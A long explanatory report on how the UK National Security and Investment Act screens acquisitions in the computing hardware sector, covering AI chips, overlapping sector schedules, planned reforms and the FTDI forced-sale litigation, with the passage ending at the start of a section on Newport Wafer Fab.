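# The UK's Computing Hardware Investment-Screening Sector and AI Chips

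## How the Act works and what its computing hardware sector covers

The *National Security and Investment Act 2021* (the NSI Act) lets UK ministers screen purchases of businesses and other assets for risks to national security. Ministers can clear a purchase, attach conditions to it, block it, or unwind it after completion. Notification is voluntary in most of the economy, but in 17 sectors the buyer must notify the government and wait for approval before completing the deal. Computing hardware is one of these sectors. It covers the design and manufacture of processors and memory chips, and its legal definition names processors for artificial intelligence. This makes it the part of the regime closest to AI compute, meaning the processors, memory and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models.

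The Act came into force on 4 January 2022. The Investment Security Unit, a team in the Cabinet Office, runs the process. The Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a cabinet minister, makes the decisions. Louise Haigh has held that post since July 2026.

### From notification to final order

The process begins with a "trigger event", which occurs when somebody gains control of a qualifying entity or a qualifying asset. A qualifying entity is any organisation, such as a company, partnership, trust or university. A qualifying asset is land, moveable property such as equipment, or information with economic value. The Act's examples of such information include source code, algorithms and designs. A chip factory's etching machine and a processor's layout are both qualifying assets. Foreign entities and assets also qualify if they have a sufficient link to the UK. A foreign company has such a link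 if it does business in the UK or only sells to customers there.

A buyer can gain control of an entity in four ways:

- its shareholding rises above 25%, rises above 50%, or reaches 75%;
- its voting rights cross one of the same lines;
- it acquires enough votes to pass or block a class of resolution governing the entity's affairs;
- it becomes able "materially to influence" the entity's policy, which can happen well below 25%.

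An increase in a shareholding that does not cross a threshold is not usually a trigger event. The government's process guidance, *Check if you need to tell the government about an acquisition*, gives the example of an investor whose stake rises from 20% to 30%, which is a trigger event, then to 40%, which is not, and then to 55%, which is. The test for control of an asset is looser. Someone gains control if they can use the asset, or direct its use, more than before, so a licence can be a trigger event even if ownership does not change.

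The duty to notify is much narrower than this. It arises only when a buyer gains control of an entity, through shares or votes, and the entity carries on a listed activity in the UK. Ministers listed these activities in regulations made in November 2021, *National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities)* (2021), with one schedule for each of the 17 sectors. Buyers do not have to notify the purchase of an asset, however sensitive, or of a stake that brings only material influence. The Act allows ministers to extend the duty to assets by regulation, but they have not done so. The duty also does not apply to deals completed before 4 January 2022. The parties to a deal outside the duty may notify voluntarily if it is still open to review and they want certainty. If they do not, the government can review the deal only by calling it in.

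Officials aim to accept a notification in five working days, but the average in 2025–26 was 11, according to the law firm Goodwin in *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026). Ministers then have 30 working days to clear the deal or call it in. A buyer with an unproblematic deal might therefore wait about eight weeks.

A call-in opens a full national security assessment. It lasts 30 working days, ministers can add 45 more, and the buyer can agree to a further extension. Counting from acceptance, a difficult case can take 105 working days, or about five months, before any voluntary extension. It can take longer if officials formally demand information during the assessment, because the clock stops each time they do. Ministers can also issue an interim order to stop the parties from taking steps such as transferring technology before the decision.

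The legal test gets stricter as a case proceeds. To call in a deal, the minister needs only a reasonable suspicion that it has created, or may create, a risk to national security. To make a final order under section 26 of the Act, the minister must be satisfied on the balance of probabilities that there is such a risk. A final order can impose conditions on the deal, block it or unwind it. Otherwise, the minister issues a final notification, which permanently clears the deal unless someone gave the government false or misleading information.

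Ministers can also call in deals that nobody notified, within the limits in section 2. They must do so within six months of becoming aware of the deal and within five years of the deal taking place. The five-year limit does not apply if the buyer should have notified the deal but completed it without approval. For deals done between 12 November 2020 and 3 January 2022, the five years run from the Act's commencement, so that window closes in the first days of January 2027. Ministers used it to call in the 2021 purchase of the Scottish chip designer FTDI. They cannot call in deals completed before 12 November 2020.

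If a buyer completes a notifiable acquisition without approval, the acquisition is void, meaning it has no legal effect. Doing so without reasonable excuse is also an offence under section 32, and the civil penalty can reach £10 million or 5% of the organisation's global turnover, whichever is higher. Anyone materially affected by the acquisition being void can apply for retrospective validation, and a minister who learns of such a deal has six months either to validate it or to call it in. The law firm White & Case reports in *UK FDI* (2026) that the Cabinet Office identified 43 completions without approval in 2025–26, accepted assurances that they would not recur, and has never imposed a penalty for failure to notify. The risk of not legally owning the shares it has paid for is therefore probably a stronger reason for an investor to file than the risk of a penalty.

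### The regime's numbers for 2025–26

The government received 1,324 notifications in the year to 31 March 2026, up from 1,143 the year before, according to the Cabinet Office's *National Security and Investment Act 2021: Annual Report 2025-26* (2026). Travers Smith's *NSI Act Annual Report 2026* (2026) breaks the total into 1,135 mandatory notifications, 147 voluntary ones and 42 applications for retrospective validation.

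Officials finished reviewing 1,220 notifications and called in 4.4% of them, according to the Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026). The law firm Bristows puts that at 54 deals, and adds six that officials called in without notification after monitoring the market. Together they make up the year's 60 call-in notices. White & Case reports 44 retrospective applications and four un-notified call-ins, but those figures do not fit the totals. The call-in rate has hardly changed in three years.

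Ministers made nine final orders, down from 17 a year earlier. Eight imposed conditions and one blocked a deal. The blocked deal was a Chinese-backed acquisition of tangible and intangible assets from Versarien, a UK graphene company, according to Dan Spacie's *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI. Buyers do not have to notify the government of asset purchases like this one.

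Buyers face the same duty whatever their nationality, and UK investors accounted for 72% of notifications and five of the nine final orders. Chinese investors accounted for 2% of notifications but 30% of call-ins and three final orders (one deal can have investors from several countries). Dechert's *Insights from the Latest UK National Security and Investment Act Report* criticises the annual report for not explaining the concerns behind individual call-ins, so anyone studying how ministers think about chips must rely on the short notices of final orders.

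### Schedule 6, clause by clause

The computing hardware sector is Schedule 6 to the regulations. The text is short, and it remains the law until ministers carry out their plan to fold it into a wider Semiconductors schedule. Most of its reach comes from one definition. A "computer processing unit" sounds like the familiar CPU, but the term takes in six kinds of chip:

- a **central processing unit** (CPU), the general-purpose processor that runs a computer's programs;
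- a **field programmable gate array** (FPGA), a chip whose logic the customer configures after manufacture;
- a **microcontroller**, a small processor with its own memory and connections, of the sort found in cars and washing machines;
- a **system on chip**, which combines a processor with other functions on one piece of silicon, as in a smartphone;
- a **graphics processor unit** (GPU), which performs many calculations in parallel, and which engineers first built for images and now use heavily for AI;
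- a **specialist processor for artificial intelligence applications**.

Schedule 6 does not define artificial intelligence. The government's guidance on the sectors, *National Security and Investment Act: details of the 17 types of notifiable acquisitions*, uses the definition from the separate AI schedule. That definition roughly covers technology for programming or training a device to perceive its environment through data, interpret that data in a way that approximates cognition, and make predictions or decisions. The guidance's examples of specialist processors include neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate neurons, and approximate processors, which give up some exactness to save time or energy. A chip that did not meet the AI definition could still be in scope as a GPU or a system on chip.

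The schedule then lists three groups of activity. An entity needs only one of them.

Paragraph 3(a) covers owning, creating, supplying or exploiting intellectual property that relates to any of five things. The first is processing units. The second is their architectural, logical or physical designs, which include the overall plan of a chip, the description of its logic in register transfer language, and the geometric layout that a factory prints. The third is the instruction set architecture, which is the set of basic commands that a processor can carry out and into which software must ultimately be translated. The fourth is code in a low-level language that can control how a processor operates, such as drivers or microcode (the instructions inside a processor that carry out its commands). The fifth is integrated circuits for memory, including both established types such as DRAM and flash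 and newer ones such as magnetic memory.

Both the four verbs and the five nouns determine whether a company is in scope. A company that only holds processor patents is in scope because it owns them. A company that licenses another firm's processor core and builds it into its own chip is exploiting intellectual property. The schedule does not make clear whether the same is true of a manufacturer that buys finished chips and solders them into a product. The guidance also stretches the word "designs" by including among its examples electronic design automation software, which engineers use to draw and test chips.

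Paragraph 3(b) covers businesses that design, maintain or deliver a service for securely provisioning or managing roots of trust or low-level control code. A root of trust is a hardware, firmware or software component that performs critical security functions and that the rest of the system trusts without checking. A typical example is a secret cryptographic key bound to a chip, which the chip can use to prove its identity. Provisioning means putting such keys or code in place, and management means looking after them later. A firm that loads keys into processors for a chipmaker would be covered, even if it had never designed a processor.

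**Fabrication and packaging.** Paragraph 3(c) covers the physical manufacture of processing units and memory chips. Fabrication means making the circuit on a semiconductor wafer, through steps such as lithography (printing the pattern), etching (cutting it) and ion implantation (altering the silicon's electrical properties). Packaging means preparing the finished die, bonding its connections and sealing it in a case. The definition expressly excludes mounting packaged chips on circuit boards, so a company that only assembles servers falls outside it. The guidance is narrower than the law. It describes the paragraph as covering the manufacture of "central processing units (CPU)", but the schedule covers all six kinds of processing unit, so a buyer of a GPU packaging plant should go by the schedule.

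Schedule 6 probably covers a company that designs chips as a sideline, because section 6 of the Act provides for a specified activity to count whether or not the entity also does other things. The argument for excluding such a company looks weak. It relies on a literal reading of Schedule 6, which describes an entity whose activities "consist of" the listed ones, while the advanced materials schedule has "consist of or include".

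Schedule 6 has no thresholds. It applies regardless of a chip's processing speed, the fineness of its manufacturing process, the company's turnover or the customer's use for the chip. The same rules therefore apply to a start-up with a microcontroller for toasters and a company with a data-centre AI accelerator. Leaving thresholds out was a choice, because other parts of the same regulations have them. Many communications providers are in scope only if their UK turnover exceeds £50 million, and the advanced materials schedule covers high-power lasers only from one kilowatt upwards.

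### A buyer takes 30% of an AI chip designer

Suppose an investor with no existing stake agrees to buy 30% of the shares in a UK company that designs AI processors in Cambridge. The company owns no factory and pays a manufacturer abroad to make its chips.

The company is a qualifying entity. It creates and owns intellectual property in specialist AI processors and their designs, which is enough under paragraph 3(a) even though it fabricates nothing, and it does the work in the UK, as the regulations require. The investor's stake rises from zero to above 25%, so this is a notifiable acquisition. The investor must file a notification and wait for approval before completing, even if it is a British pension fund.

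Small changes to the deal produce different answers:

| Deal | Must the buyer notify? | Can ministers call it in? |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the shares, with a board seat that brings material influence | No | Yes |
| A later rise from 30% to 40% | No | Usually not, as it crosses no line |
| A later rise from 30% to 55% | Yes | Yes |
| Purchase of the processor designs, or a licence to use them, without any shares | No | Yes |
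| 30% of a foreign company that designs its chips abroad and only sells them to UK customers | No | Yes |

Licences are a difficult case for a regime concerned with AI chips, because a rival that wants the technology may have little use for the company. It can license the designs instead, and the government will learn of the deal only if a party reports it voluntarily or an official notices it.

### The objection that the definition is too broad

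Lawyers complained about the breadth of Schedule 6 within months of its entry into force. Vik Khurana, a partner at Bristows, argued in *The 'computing hardware' sector and the NS&I Act* that the definition covers the whole range of hardware, whether or not anyone uses it for national security or critical infrastructure. A buyer would have to notify the government of the purchase of a business whose chips go into smartphones or voice assistants, which Khurana thought "relatively benign in national security terms". The definition also covers firms that may not think of themselves as chip companies, such as a cybersecurity business that develops roots of trust.

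The definition of "fabricating" covers circuits made on a semiconductor substrate *or* with other advanced materials, so ordinary silicon manufacturers can tell that they meet it without consulting the advanced materials schedule. Khurana's further suggestion that manufacturers must check that schedule to find out whether they are "fabricating" anything therefore seems mistaken.

Khurana also noted that the likely reply to the main objection is that chips are dual-use, meaning that someone can adapt a product built for a harmless purpose to a sensitive one. More importantly, the development work and supply chain are broadly the same for a phone and for a nuclear reactor's control system, so a hostile owner of a consumer chip business could learn things it could use against sensitive systems. Bristows' *The NS&I Act and the 'Computing Hardware' sector* (2022) gives the example of Arm, a British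 company whose processor designs are in most people's phones and which also had ambitions in AI. The official guidance similarly warns that risks can emerge "upstream of the final product".

The reply explains why a rule based on end use would fail, since the same design can have many uses. It is less convincing as a reason for having no minimum performance threshold, because the know-how in a very simple microcontroller is presumably widespread and of little help to an adversary.

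Khurana suggested judging the definition by how often the government intervened. If it seldom did, the balance might be about right. Interventions were rare in 2025–26, when the government cleared 95.6% of reviewed notifications within the 30-day period. But this also means that the great majority of buyers had to file and wait for deals that raised no concerns, and the figure covers all 17 sectors, so it cannot show whether the computing hardware definition is right. A performance threshold would spare some of those buyers from filing, but it would be difficult to apply to the company in the example above if its AI processor were still a design, with no chip to measure.

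## Where computing hardware ends and the AI and other sectors begin

The computing hardware schedule covers certain components, regardless of their use. Three related schedules in the same regulations, *The National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition)* (2021), use different criteria. Coverage under the AI schedule (Schedule 3) depends on the purpose for which a company develops AI. The semiconductor part of the advanced materials schedule (Schedule 1) covers a long list of technologies, and coverage under the data infrastructure schedule (Schedule 9) depends mostly on whether the customer is a public body.

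A buyer must notify if the target falls within any one of the 17 schedules, so an overlap between two of them makes little practical difference. The boundaries matter most for a company just outside computing hardware, because it may not be in any sector.

### AI by purpose, chips by component

Schedule 3 has a two-part test. The company must do research into AI, or develop or produce goods, software or technology that use it. It must also do this for at least one of three purposes:

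- the identification or tracking of objects, people or events;
- advanced robotics, which roughly means versatile machines that act autonomously or carry sophisticated surveillance sensors (self-driving vehicles can count, but robot vacuum cleaners do not);
- cyber security.

A company that trains a model to find tanks in satellite images meets both parts of the AI sector's test. On the wording, a company that trains a model to find ripe strawberries also meets both, because "objects" has no qualifier. A company whose model composes music meets only the first part, so the model does not bring it into the AI sector. If that company also designed a specialist AI processor to run the model, the processor would bring it into the computing hardware sector, because Schedule 6 has no purpose test.

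The AI schedule is hard to apply to general-purpose models. Ministers made the regulations in November 2021, a year before the release of ChatGPT, and the three listed purposes suit products built for one job. A large language model may be able to both identify people in photographs and find flaws in software. A developer that sells such a model as a cyber security tool is developing AI for a listed purpose. If the developer sells it for general use instead, it could argue that it did not develop the model for any listed purpose, even if the model can serve one. A cautious buyer would probably notify the government anyway rather than risk a void deal.

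### The semiconductor part of advanced materials

Schedule 1 overlaps heavily with computing hardware, which Schedule 6 covers. Its semiconductor entry includes "chip and device fabrication", the packaging of processed chips, and "chip and device design". Its examples of chips include field programmable gate arrays and systems on chip, which Schedule 6 also names. A company that designs a system on chip is therefore in both sectors.

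Schedule 1 also covers technologies that Schedule 6 does not, including application-specific integrated circuits, which are chips designed for one task. A company that makes switch chips, which pass data between the processors in an AI cluster, might argue that it makes no "computer processing unit" and so falls outside Schedule 6, but Schedule 1 would still cover it as a chip designer. Schedule 1 also covers compound semiconductors for radio equipment, such as gallium nitride, and high-performance thermal cameras. It extends to "enablers", which are unlisted materials or processes that manufacturers use to make or apply the listed technologies.

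Schedule 6 for its part adds instruction sets, low-level control code and services for roots of trust, none of which is obviously "chip design".

Schedule 1 is poorly drafted in places. One part of its definition of "semiconductor" reads "the accessibility of design and production for semiconductor devices and chips", which does not describe a semiconductor. A company deciding whether it is in scope may need to interpret that phrase and read two schedules, which is a good argument for merging the two.

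### Data infrastructure

Schedule 9 covers infrastructure that stores, processes or transmits data for the administration and operation of a listed public authority, such as the Ministry of Defence or the Meteorological Office. The company must have a contract with the authority or be a subcontractor that has been told of its place in the supply chain. The schedule also covers some connections to submarine cables, and infrastructure that public communications providers use to exchange traffic, if no such provider owns it. The schedule does not mention processors.

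A company is in scope if it owns or operates the infrastructure, manages the building that contains it, or has administrative access. Companies that install or repair equipment in that building are also in scope if the work gives them physical access to the infrastructure.

### Five companies near the boundaries

**An AI chip designer that also writes model software** is clearly in scope under paragraph 3(a) of Schedule 6, because it owns intellectual property in an AI processor. It is also in the AI sector if its models are for certain purposes, such as recognising pedestrians. If the chip is specially designed for self-driving vehicles, the company may be in the advanced robotics sector as well, because Schedule 2 covers core components for such machines, including computing hardware that processes data from their sensors. The buyer has to notify even if the company is in neither of these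 other sectors.

**A model developer that rents graphics processors** gains no intellectual property in them, so on the ordinary reading it is outside Schedule 6, and whether it is covered depends on the three purposes in Schedule 3. However, large developers often write their own low-level routines to get more speed from the chips. Read literally, paragraph 3(a)(iv) could include these routines, because it covers intellectual property in "code, written in a low-level language, that can control how such units operate". The more natural reading is probably that it means drivers and microcode, which govern the processor itself, and not every program that tells a processor to multiply numbers. Schedule 6 does not define a low-level language, so the point is arguable.

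There is little doubt that a company that makes chip-design software is in scope. Because a design tool is not itself a design, the company's place in Schedule 6 depends largely on the official guidance, which counts such tools. Schedule 1 gives a firmer basis because it lists "chip and device design" under software and data. Ministers have already blocked the sale of one such company, Pulsic.

Schedules 1 and 6 both exclude mounting chips on circuit boards from "packaging", so a firm that only assembles servers from bought chips is probably outside both sectors. It would be in scope only if selling a server counted as supplying or exploiting the intellectual property in its processors, which would be a very wide reading.

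Small additions to the business could change the answer. A firm that writes its own low-level firmware to control the processors is probably within paragraph 3(a) of Schedule 6. A firm that makes its own circuit boards is in the advanced materials sector if the tracks, or the gaps between them, are narrower than 30 micrometres. A firm that installs its servers in a government data centre may be in the data infrastructure sector.

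Schedule 6 covers companies that make chips or own intellectual property in them, so a company that merely owns a commercial data centre full of AI processors falls outside it. Schedule 9 does not usually apply either if the centre serves only private customers. An investor could then buy the whole company without notifying the government, although ministers could still call the deal in. The investor would have to notify if the centre had a contract to process data for a listed authority. The position is less certain if the centre rents space to internet providers for exchanging traffic. Managing a facility that contains such an exchange is a listed activity, and Schedule 9 sets no minimum size, so even one room used for an exchange might bring the company into scope.

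### Notifications, call-ins and final orders by sector

One acquisition can count in several sectors, so the sector shares for 2025–26 add up to more than 100%. Defence accounted for 58% of notifications, military and dual-use goods for 23% and critical suppliers to government for 20%, according to Travers Smith.

No final order in the year appears to have involved computing hardware or AI. Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) links five of the nine orders to advanced materials, three to data infrastructure, two to military and dual-use goods, and at least one to each of five other areas, none of which is computing hardware or AI. It also reports call-ins in every sector except synthetic biology, so computing hardware, AI and advanced materials each had at least one.

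AI fell from fourth to sixth among the sectors by number of notifications, according to A&O Shearman's *Business as usual*, even though the number of AI deals was growing quickly. Advanced materials accounted for fewer than 20% of notifications but more than half of the final orders. The law firms do not give a separate count of notifications or call-ins for computing hardware, but the spreadsheet that the Cabinet Office published with its *National Security and Investment Act 2021: Annual Report 2025-26* may include one.

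Ministers still scrutinise semiconductor deals closely, as A&O Shearman point out, and many of these deals currently count as advanced materials. That category also covers other materials, so its totals don't show how many deals involved chips. Two of the category's five final orders concerned graphene, so at most three can have been mainly about chips.

### The planned Semiconductors schedule

The government consulted on new sector definitions from 22 July to 14 October 2025 and received 41 responses. Darren Jones, then the minister responsible for decisions under the Act, confirmed the plans on 12 March 2026 in the UK Government's *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026). Computing hardware will no longer be a separate sector and will join the semiconductor part of advanced materials in a new Semiconductors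 schedule. Critical minerals and water will also become separate sectors, which would bring the total from 17 to 19.

The new schedule will add several things to the existing definitions:

- advanced packaging techniques, such as placing processor and memory dies close together in one package, on which many AI chips depend;
- more of the design process for processors and memory, including research and development, according to Steptoe's *UK launches consultation on changes to mandatory notification requirements*;
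- advanced chip designs and semiconductor-related devices.

It will also cover materials that "can demonstrate semiconductor-like behaviour", a phrase McDermott's *UK Reforms National Security and Investment Regime* quotes from the consultation.

Respondents mostly welcomed the merger, but some asked the government to exclude mature chip technology and cover only devices that could pose a risk to national security. The government refused and kept the scope it had consulted on, arguing that semiconductors are dual-use and that other critical technologies depend on them. It gave only this general argument for keeping mature chips. Its warning about gaps concerned narrower proposals, such as tightening the definition of an enabler or listing particular power electronics. Akin's *UK Expands NSIA Mandatory Regime to Cover Water Sector* (2026) therefore slightly overstates the reasoning when it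 describes an express rejection justified by the risk of "significant gaps".

The government promised to clarify the definition of "packaging" and to make clear that the schedule covers the provision of all qualified or certified designs, materials, parts and products. KPMG's *What is in what is out* reports that the number of semiconductor notifications should stay the same. That is plausible if most affected companies are already in one of the two existing sectors.

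### A narrower AI schedule and a wider data infrastructure schedule

The consultation proposed removing companies that use off-the-shelf AI as an internal tool and adding some development of AI systems, including work that improves AI capabilities or "increases the speed of computation". After complaints that this was still too broad, the UK Government promised to limit one of the schedule's main conditions to entities that create or modify AI systems themselves. The condition will exclude companies that use licensed third-party systems or use AI for routine business, as well as some minor modifications and routine testing.

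This narrows the scope for companies that only use AI but could widen it for model developers, although lawyers commonly describe it simply as a narrowing. The response compares its changes with the 2025 proposals, not the law in force, and does not mention the three purposes in the current schedule. If the final text drops them, every developer of a general-purpose model could be in scope, whatever the model's purpose.

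Some respondents asked for thresholds that would bring a developer into scope only if it used more than a set amount of computation. The government did not respond to this request. A threshold would be easy to apply to a company that had already trained a large model, and it would keep many small firms out of scope. But it could miss a small model for guiding drones, which may need little computation and still be sensitive.

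The government did answer a similar request about data centres. The new data infrastructure schedule will cover all data centres that a third party operates, along with certain cloud and managed service providers. Its provisions on public-sector data will move to the schedule for critical suppliers to government. Several respondents wanted a materiality threshold to exclude unimportant centres. The government concluded that a threshold might exclude small centres that do critical work, and would let one buyer accumulate many small centres without notifying. It conceded that it could not accurately predict how many more notifications would follow.

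The Act screens ownership and control. It does not cover chip exports, which the UK controls separately, or the remote use of chips. The United States regulates both. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), scheduled to take effect on 19 November 2026, requires exporters to have a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre in any country if they know it will supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a group of countries that includes China.

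For the five companies above, the reform would change the duty to notify mainly for the model developer and the data centre:

| Target company | Must the buyer notify now? | Under the planned schedules |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip designer that also writes models | Yes | Yes |
| Developer of general-purpose models on rented processors | Arguable | Probably, unless the three purposes remain |
| Maker of chip-design software | Yes | Yes |
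| Assembler of servers from bought chips | Probably not | Probably not, subject to the new definition of packaging |
| Data centre that rents AI processors to private customers | Usually not | Yes, if it is a third-party operator |

The right-hand column is provisional. Since publishing the draft schedules for consultation, the government has promised changes to the Semiconductors and AI drafts, so a company cannot safely rely on their wording.

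The UK Government's *Greater certainty for British businesses as national security investment rules refined* confirms that the existing rules stay in force until new regulations take effect. Ministers said in March that they would lay those regulations before Parliament later in 2026. In late September, Spacie's article for RUSI still described the changes as "subject to secondary legislation", and there is no sign that ministers have laid the regulations since. Both Houses had to approve the 2021 regulations before they could take effect. If the new regulations follow the same procedure, buyers should have some warning before the new definitions apply.

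## Cases about who owns chip companies and factories

Ministers have ordered the sale of two UK chip businesses, FTDI in Glasgow and Newport Wafer Fab in South Wales. In both cases the buyer took control in 2021, before the NSI Act came into force, so it had no duty to notify and ministers had to call the deal in for review. Neither business makes AI processors. SoftBank's purchase of Graphcore and Nvidia's abandoned bid for Arm matter far more to AI compute, but much less is public about how ministers saw the security risks of those deals.

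### FTDI and its buyers

Future Technology Devices International (FTDI) designs USB bridge chips, which allow older hardware to exchange data with newer systems. Manufacturers use them in industrial controls, communications equipment, cars and consumer electronics, according to Li, in *UK Deadline Triggers Forced Sale of Chinese Stake in Chipmaker FTDI*. The company has about 20% of the world market, according to Caixin's *Chinese Consortium Forced to Sell U.K. Chipmaker FTDI in National Security Crackdown* (2026). It owns no factory. Its bridge chips do none of the calculation that trains or runs an AI model, so FTDI matters very little to AI compute.

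On 7 December 2021 a UK company called FTDI Holding bought 80.2% of FTDI for about $414 million. Five Chinese funds own FTDI Holding through intermediate companies. Their general partner is JAC Capital, a private equity firm 51% owned by a Chinese state-owned company. The founder's family trust, which had owned 96.5% of FTDI through Stoneyford Investments, kept the remaining 19.8%.

BCLP's *UK investment screening* confirms that the buyer did not have to notify because the deal predated the Act. Ministers have never said which sector FTDI would belong to today. Its bridge chips fit most easily under "chip and device design" in the advanced materials schedule. Flaherty's *UK chip designer FTDI forced to sell China stake* reports that FTDI also designs graphics controllers. These might count as graphics processors under the computing hardware schedule. Both classifications are inferences, and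 both depend on FTDI carrying on the activity in the UK, which is open to question because its management and research have been in Singapore since the early 2010s.

### How officials missed the deal

The High Court's judgment in *FTDI Holding Limited v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the Investment Security Unit works. In August 2022 an official in another department warned the unit that a Chinese company, Electric Connector Technology (ECT), was buying FTDI or had already bought it. The official wrote, "Pretty sure this should be a mandatory notification", but did not name a sector.

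The unit opened a case. Its caseworker checked the public company register, which showed that FTDI Holding had controlled FTDI since 7 December 2021, but she was looking for ECT and did not follow this up. In November FTDI told officials that the ECT deal had failed, and they closed the case. ECT was already an indirect investor in FTDI through one of the five funds.

The unit's director learned on 23 May 2023 that FTDI Holding might have bought the company. On 20 November, Oliver Dowden, then Deputy Prime Minister, decided to call the deal in. Officials emailed the notice two days later, the last day the Act's six-month limit allowed.

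### The two risks and the order to sell

At first officials told the parties about only one risk, that FTDI's technology would go to China and be used against UK security interests. In August 2024 they added a second, that JAC Capital could use its control of FTDI to disrupt critical national infrastructure containing FTDI's products. FTDI and its owner replied that the company had very few UK customers, did not control where its chips ended up and could not manipulate them after sale. They also said customers could buy similar chips elsewhere, and they offered safeguards that would not require the owner to sell.

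Most departments agreed that only a full sale would be enough, but the Treasury disagreed. Pat McFadden, then Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, signed the final order on 5 November 2024, almost a year after the call-in. The order required FTDI Holding to sell its entire 80.2% stake.

The public notice, the UK government's *Acquisition of 80.2% of shares in Future Technology Devices International Limited* (2024), lists both risks but omits the order's references to China and JAC Capital. More importantly, officials had recommended the sale because of the infrastructure risk alone, and had advised McFadden that a final order against the technology risk would be "neither necessary nor proportionate". Someone who read only the notice would reasonably think that the fear of losing chip technology to China had helped to justify the sale. Other notices may mislead in the same way, and most cases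 have no court judgment to check them against.

The government has kept secret its evidence on how the owner of a USB chip company could disrupt infrastructure. One possible way is through the driver software that a computer needs to communicate with the chip, though no official has said publicly that drivers were the concern. In 2022 officials asked FTDI whether users could do without its software. In 2014 FTDI had released a Windows driver that disabled counterfeit copies of its chips in devices already in use, which makes its claim to have no power over chips after sale less convincing.

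City AM's *Chinese-owned UK chipmaker still awaiting sale after government order* links the scrutiny to the reported discovery of FTDI components in a captured Russian tank. The discovery is weak evidence for either risk, because a widely sold component can reach a Russian factory regardless of who owns the company that designed it.

### The court refuses to suspend the order

FTDI Holding asked the High Court in December 2024 to review the order and to suspend it in the meantime. The court refused the suspension on 17 January 2025 and gave its reasons on 7 February in *FTDI Holding Ltd v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2025).

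The judges accepted that money would not fully compensate FTDI Holding for losing a strategic investment. But because the case concerned property rather than personal liberty, damages would give the company some protection, while no payment could make up for harm to national security. The judges heard the government's security evidence in closed session, where security-cleared lawyers called special advocates argued for the company's interests but could not tell it what they had heard. At that stage the court could not call the government's view of the risk irrational, so it had to treat the risk as established. It also ordered that the full hearing be held quickly, and expected it to finish before any irrevocable step towards a sale.

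### When the government became "aware"

The full judgment followed on 25 July 2025. FTDI Holding's most promising argument was that the six-month period for calling in the purchase had run out, because officials had seen evidence of the deal in 2022. The court took the rare step of letting the company's lawyers cross-examine two officials about what they had known.

The government replied that only the minister's own knowledge counted, and that Dowden had known nothing until November 2023. The court rejected this. If the government were right, the six months could start again with each change of minister, and officials could investigate a deal for years before the period began. The relevant knowledge is the Investment Security Unit's, and what other departments know counts only once it reaches the unit.

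FTDI Holding still lost, because the court took "aware" to mean that officials must know somebody has gained control and appreciate that the deal may need investigating under the Act. In 2022 the unit had the relevant facts in its case file, but nobody there had recognised them as a deal of interest. The six months therefore began on 23 May 2023.

This reading makes sense because the Act defines a gain of control so broadly that officials are bound to know of many harmless ones. If the six months began as soon as officials learned of a deal, ministers could lose their power over a dangerous one before anyone had noticed the danger. But the reading leaves investors uncertain, because entering a purchase in the public register does not start the six months and a buyer cannot easily find out when officials grasped its importance. An investor who wants certainty about a deal outside the mandatory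 sectors therefore has a strong reason to notify voluntarily.

FTDI Holding also complained that officials had sent the call-in notice only to FTDI, which forwarded it a day after the deadline. The court held that the notice was in time. Officials had no address for the holding company, and the rules allowed them to use any email address they reasonably believed would reach it.

### Inadequate reasons and judicial deference

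The Act requires a final order to state the reasons for making it. FTDI Holding's order described each of the two risks in one sentence and added that the minister thought a sale necessary and proportionate. The judge called this "largely formulaic, uninformative and by no means comprehensive", and held that it did not amount to reasons. Ministers may remove sensitive material from the copy they send to a company, but the original must still contain proper reasons. The original of FTDI Holding's order contained nothing more than the company's copy.

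The breach did not change the result because McFadden had proper reasons in the advice he received, and the court concluded that Parliament had not intended every defect in an order to invalidate it. Ministers have a legal duty to give reasons, but a company gains little by proving that they breached it.

FTDI Holding also argued that the forced sale was a disproportionate interference with its property. The court had to decide this question for itself, and the judge took into account that the company had bought its stake lawfully before the Act was in force. He looked most closely at whether a milder measure would have worked. He accepted that conditions on FTDI's management could reduce the risk, but the minister had judged that only a sale would reduce it enough, and the judge gave that view "a high degree of respect". He also agreed with an earlier ruling that the difference between testing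 whether a decision is proportionate and testing only whether it is rational is "in practice small".

This deference leaves a buyer little chance of winning on the substance. Linklaters' *UK court rejects first request for interim relief* (2025) points out that closed hearings also make it hard for a company to understand the concerns it has to answer. Procedural arguments look more promising, but FTDI Holding still had to sell after winning two, one on whose knowledge counts and one on the lack of reasons.

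### The sale to Willow Vision

The consortium had no buyer when the sale deadline passed in February 2026, and it asked for more time. A source close to the deal told Li that the government had rejected every alternative, including an offer to keep the shares under compliance conditions.

On 1 July 2026 ministers approved Willow Vision's purchase of the 80.2% stake in Future Technology Devices International (FTDI). The UK government's *Acquisition of an 80.2% shareholding in Future Technology Devices International Limited* (2026) describes conditions on payments, communications between the parties and FTDI's activities after completion. The only risk it cites is that FTDI's past ownership could be used to threaten infrastructure containing its products. It does not mention the technology risk, which is consistent with officials' earlier view that this risk could not justify an order.

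Ministers varied the order on 4 August, according to the Cabinet Office's *Acquisition of an 80.2% shareholding in Future Technology Devices International Limited* (2026). The sale closed eight days later for $250 million plus a contingent payment, according to an ECT filing reported in TMTPost's *电连技术：参与投资项目股权处置达成协议，已收首期款* (2026). The report does not name the buyer, but the timing suggests it was Willow Vision. The sellers received $170 million at closing and are due the other $80 million by 31 December. Ministers may have imposed conditions on payments because a deferred price keeps a financial link between a company and its former owners.

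Willow Vision bought its stake after the Act came into force, so it had to notify if FTDI was in a listed sector. The notice does not show whether Willow Vision did so.

Unless the contingent payment is large, the consortium has lost about $164 million on its purchase price. It is unlikely to recover this from the government. In a similar case in November 2025, the Court of Appeal held that the investment group LetterOne, which had been forced to sell the broadband company Upp, had no right to full compensation at market value, according to CMS's *UK Court of Appeal rules no right to full compensation*.

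### Newport Wafer Fab

The Newport case concerned Newport Wafer Fab, a factory that made power semiconductors, which switch and control electric current in cars and industrial equipment. It did not make processors or memory. Data centres need power semiconductors in their power supplies, as does most other electrical equipment.

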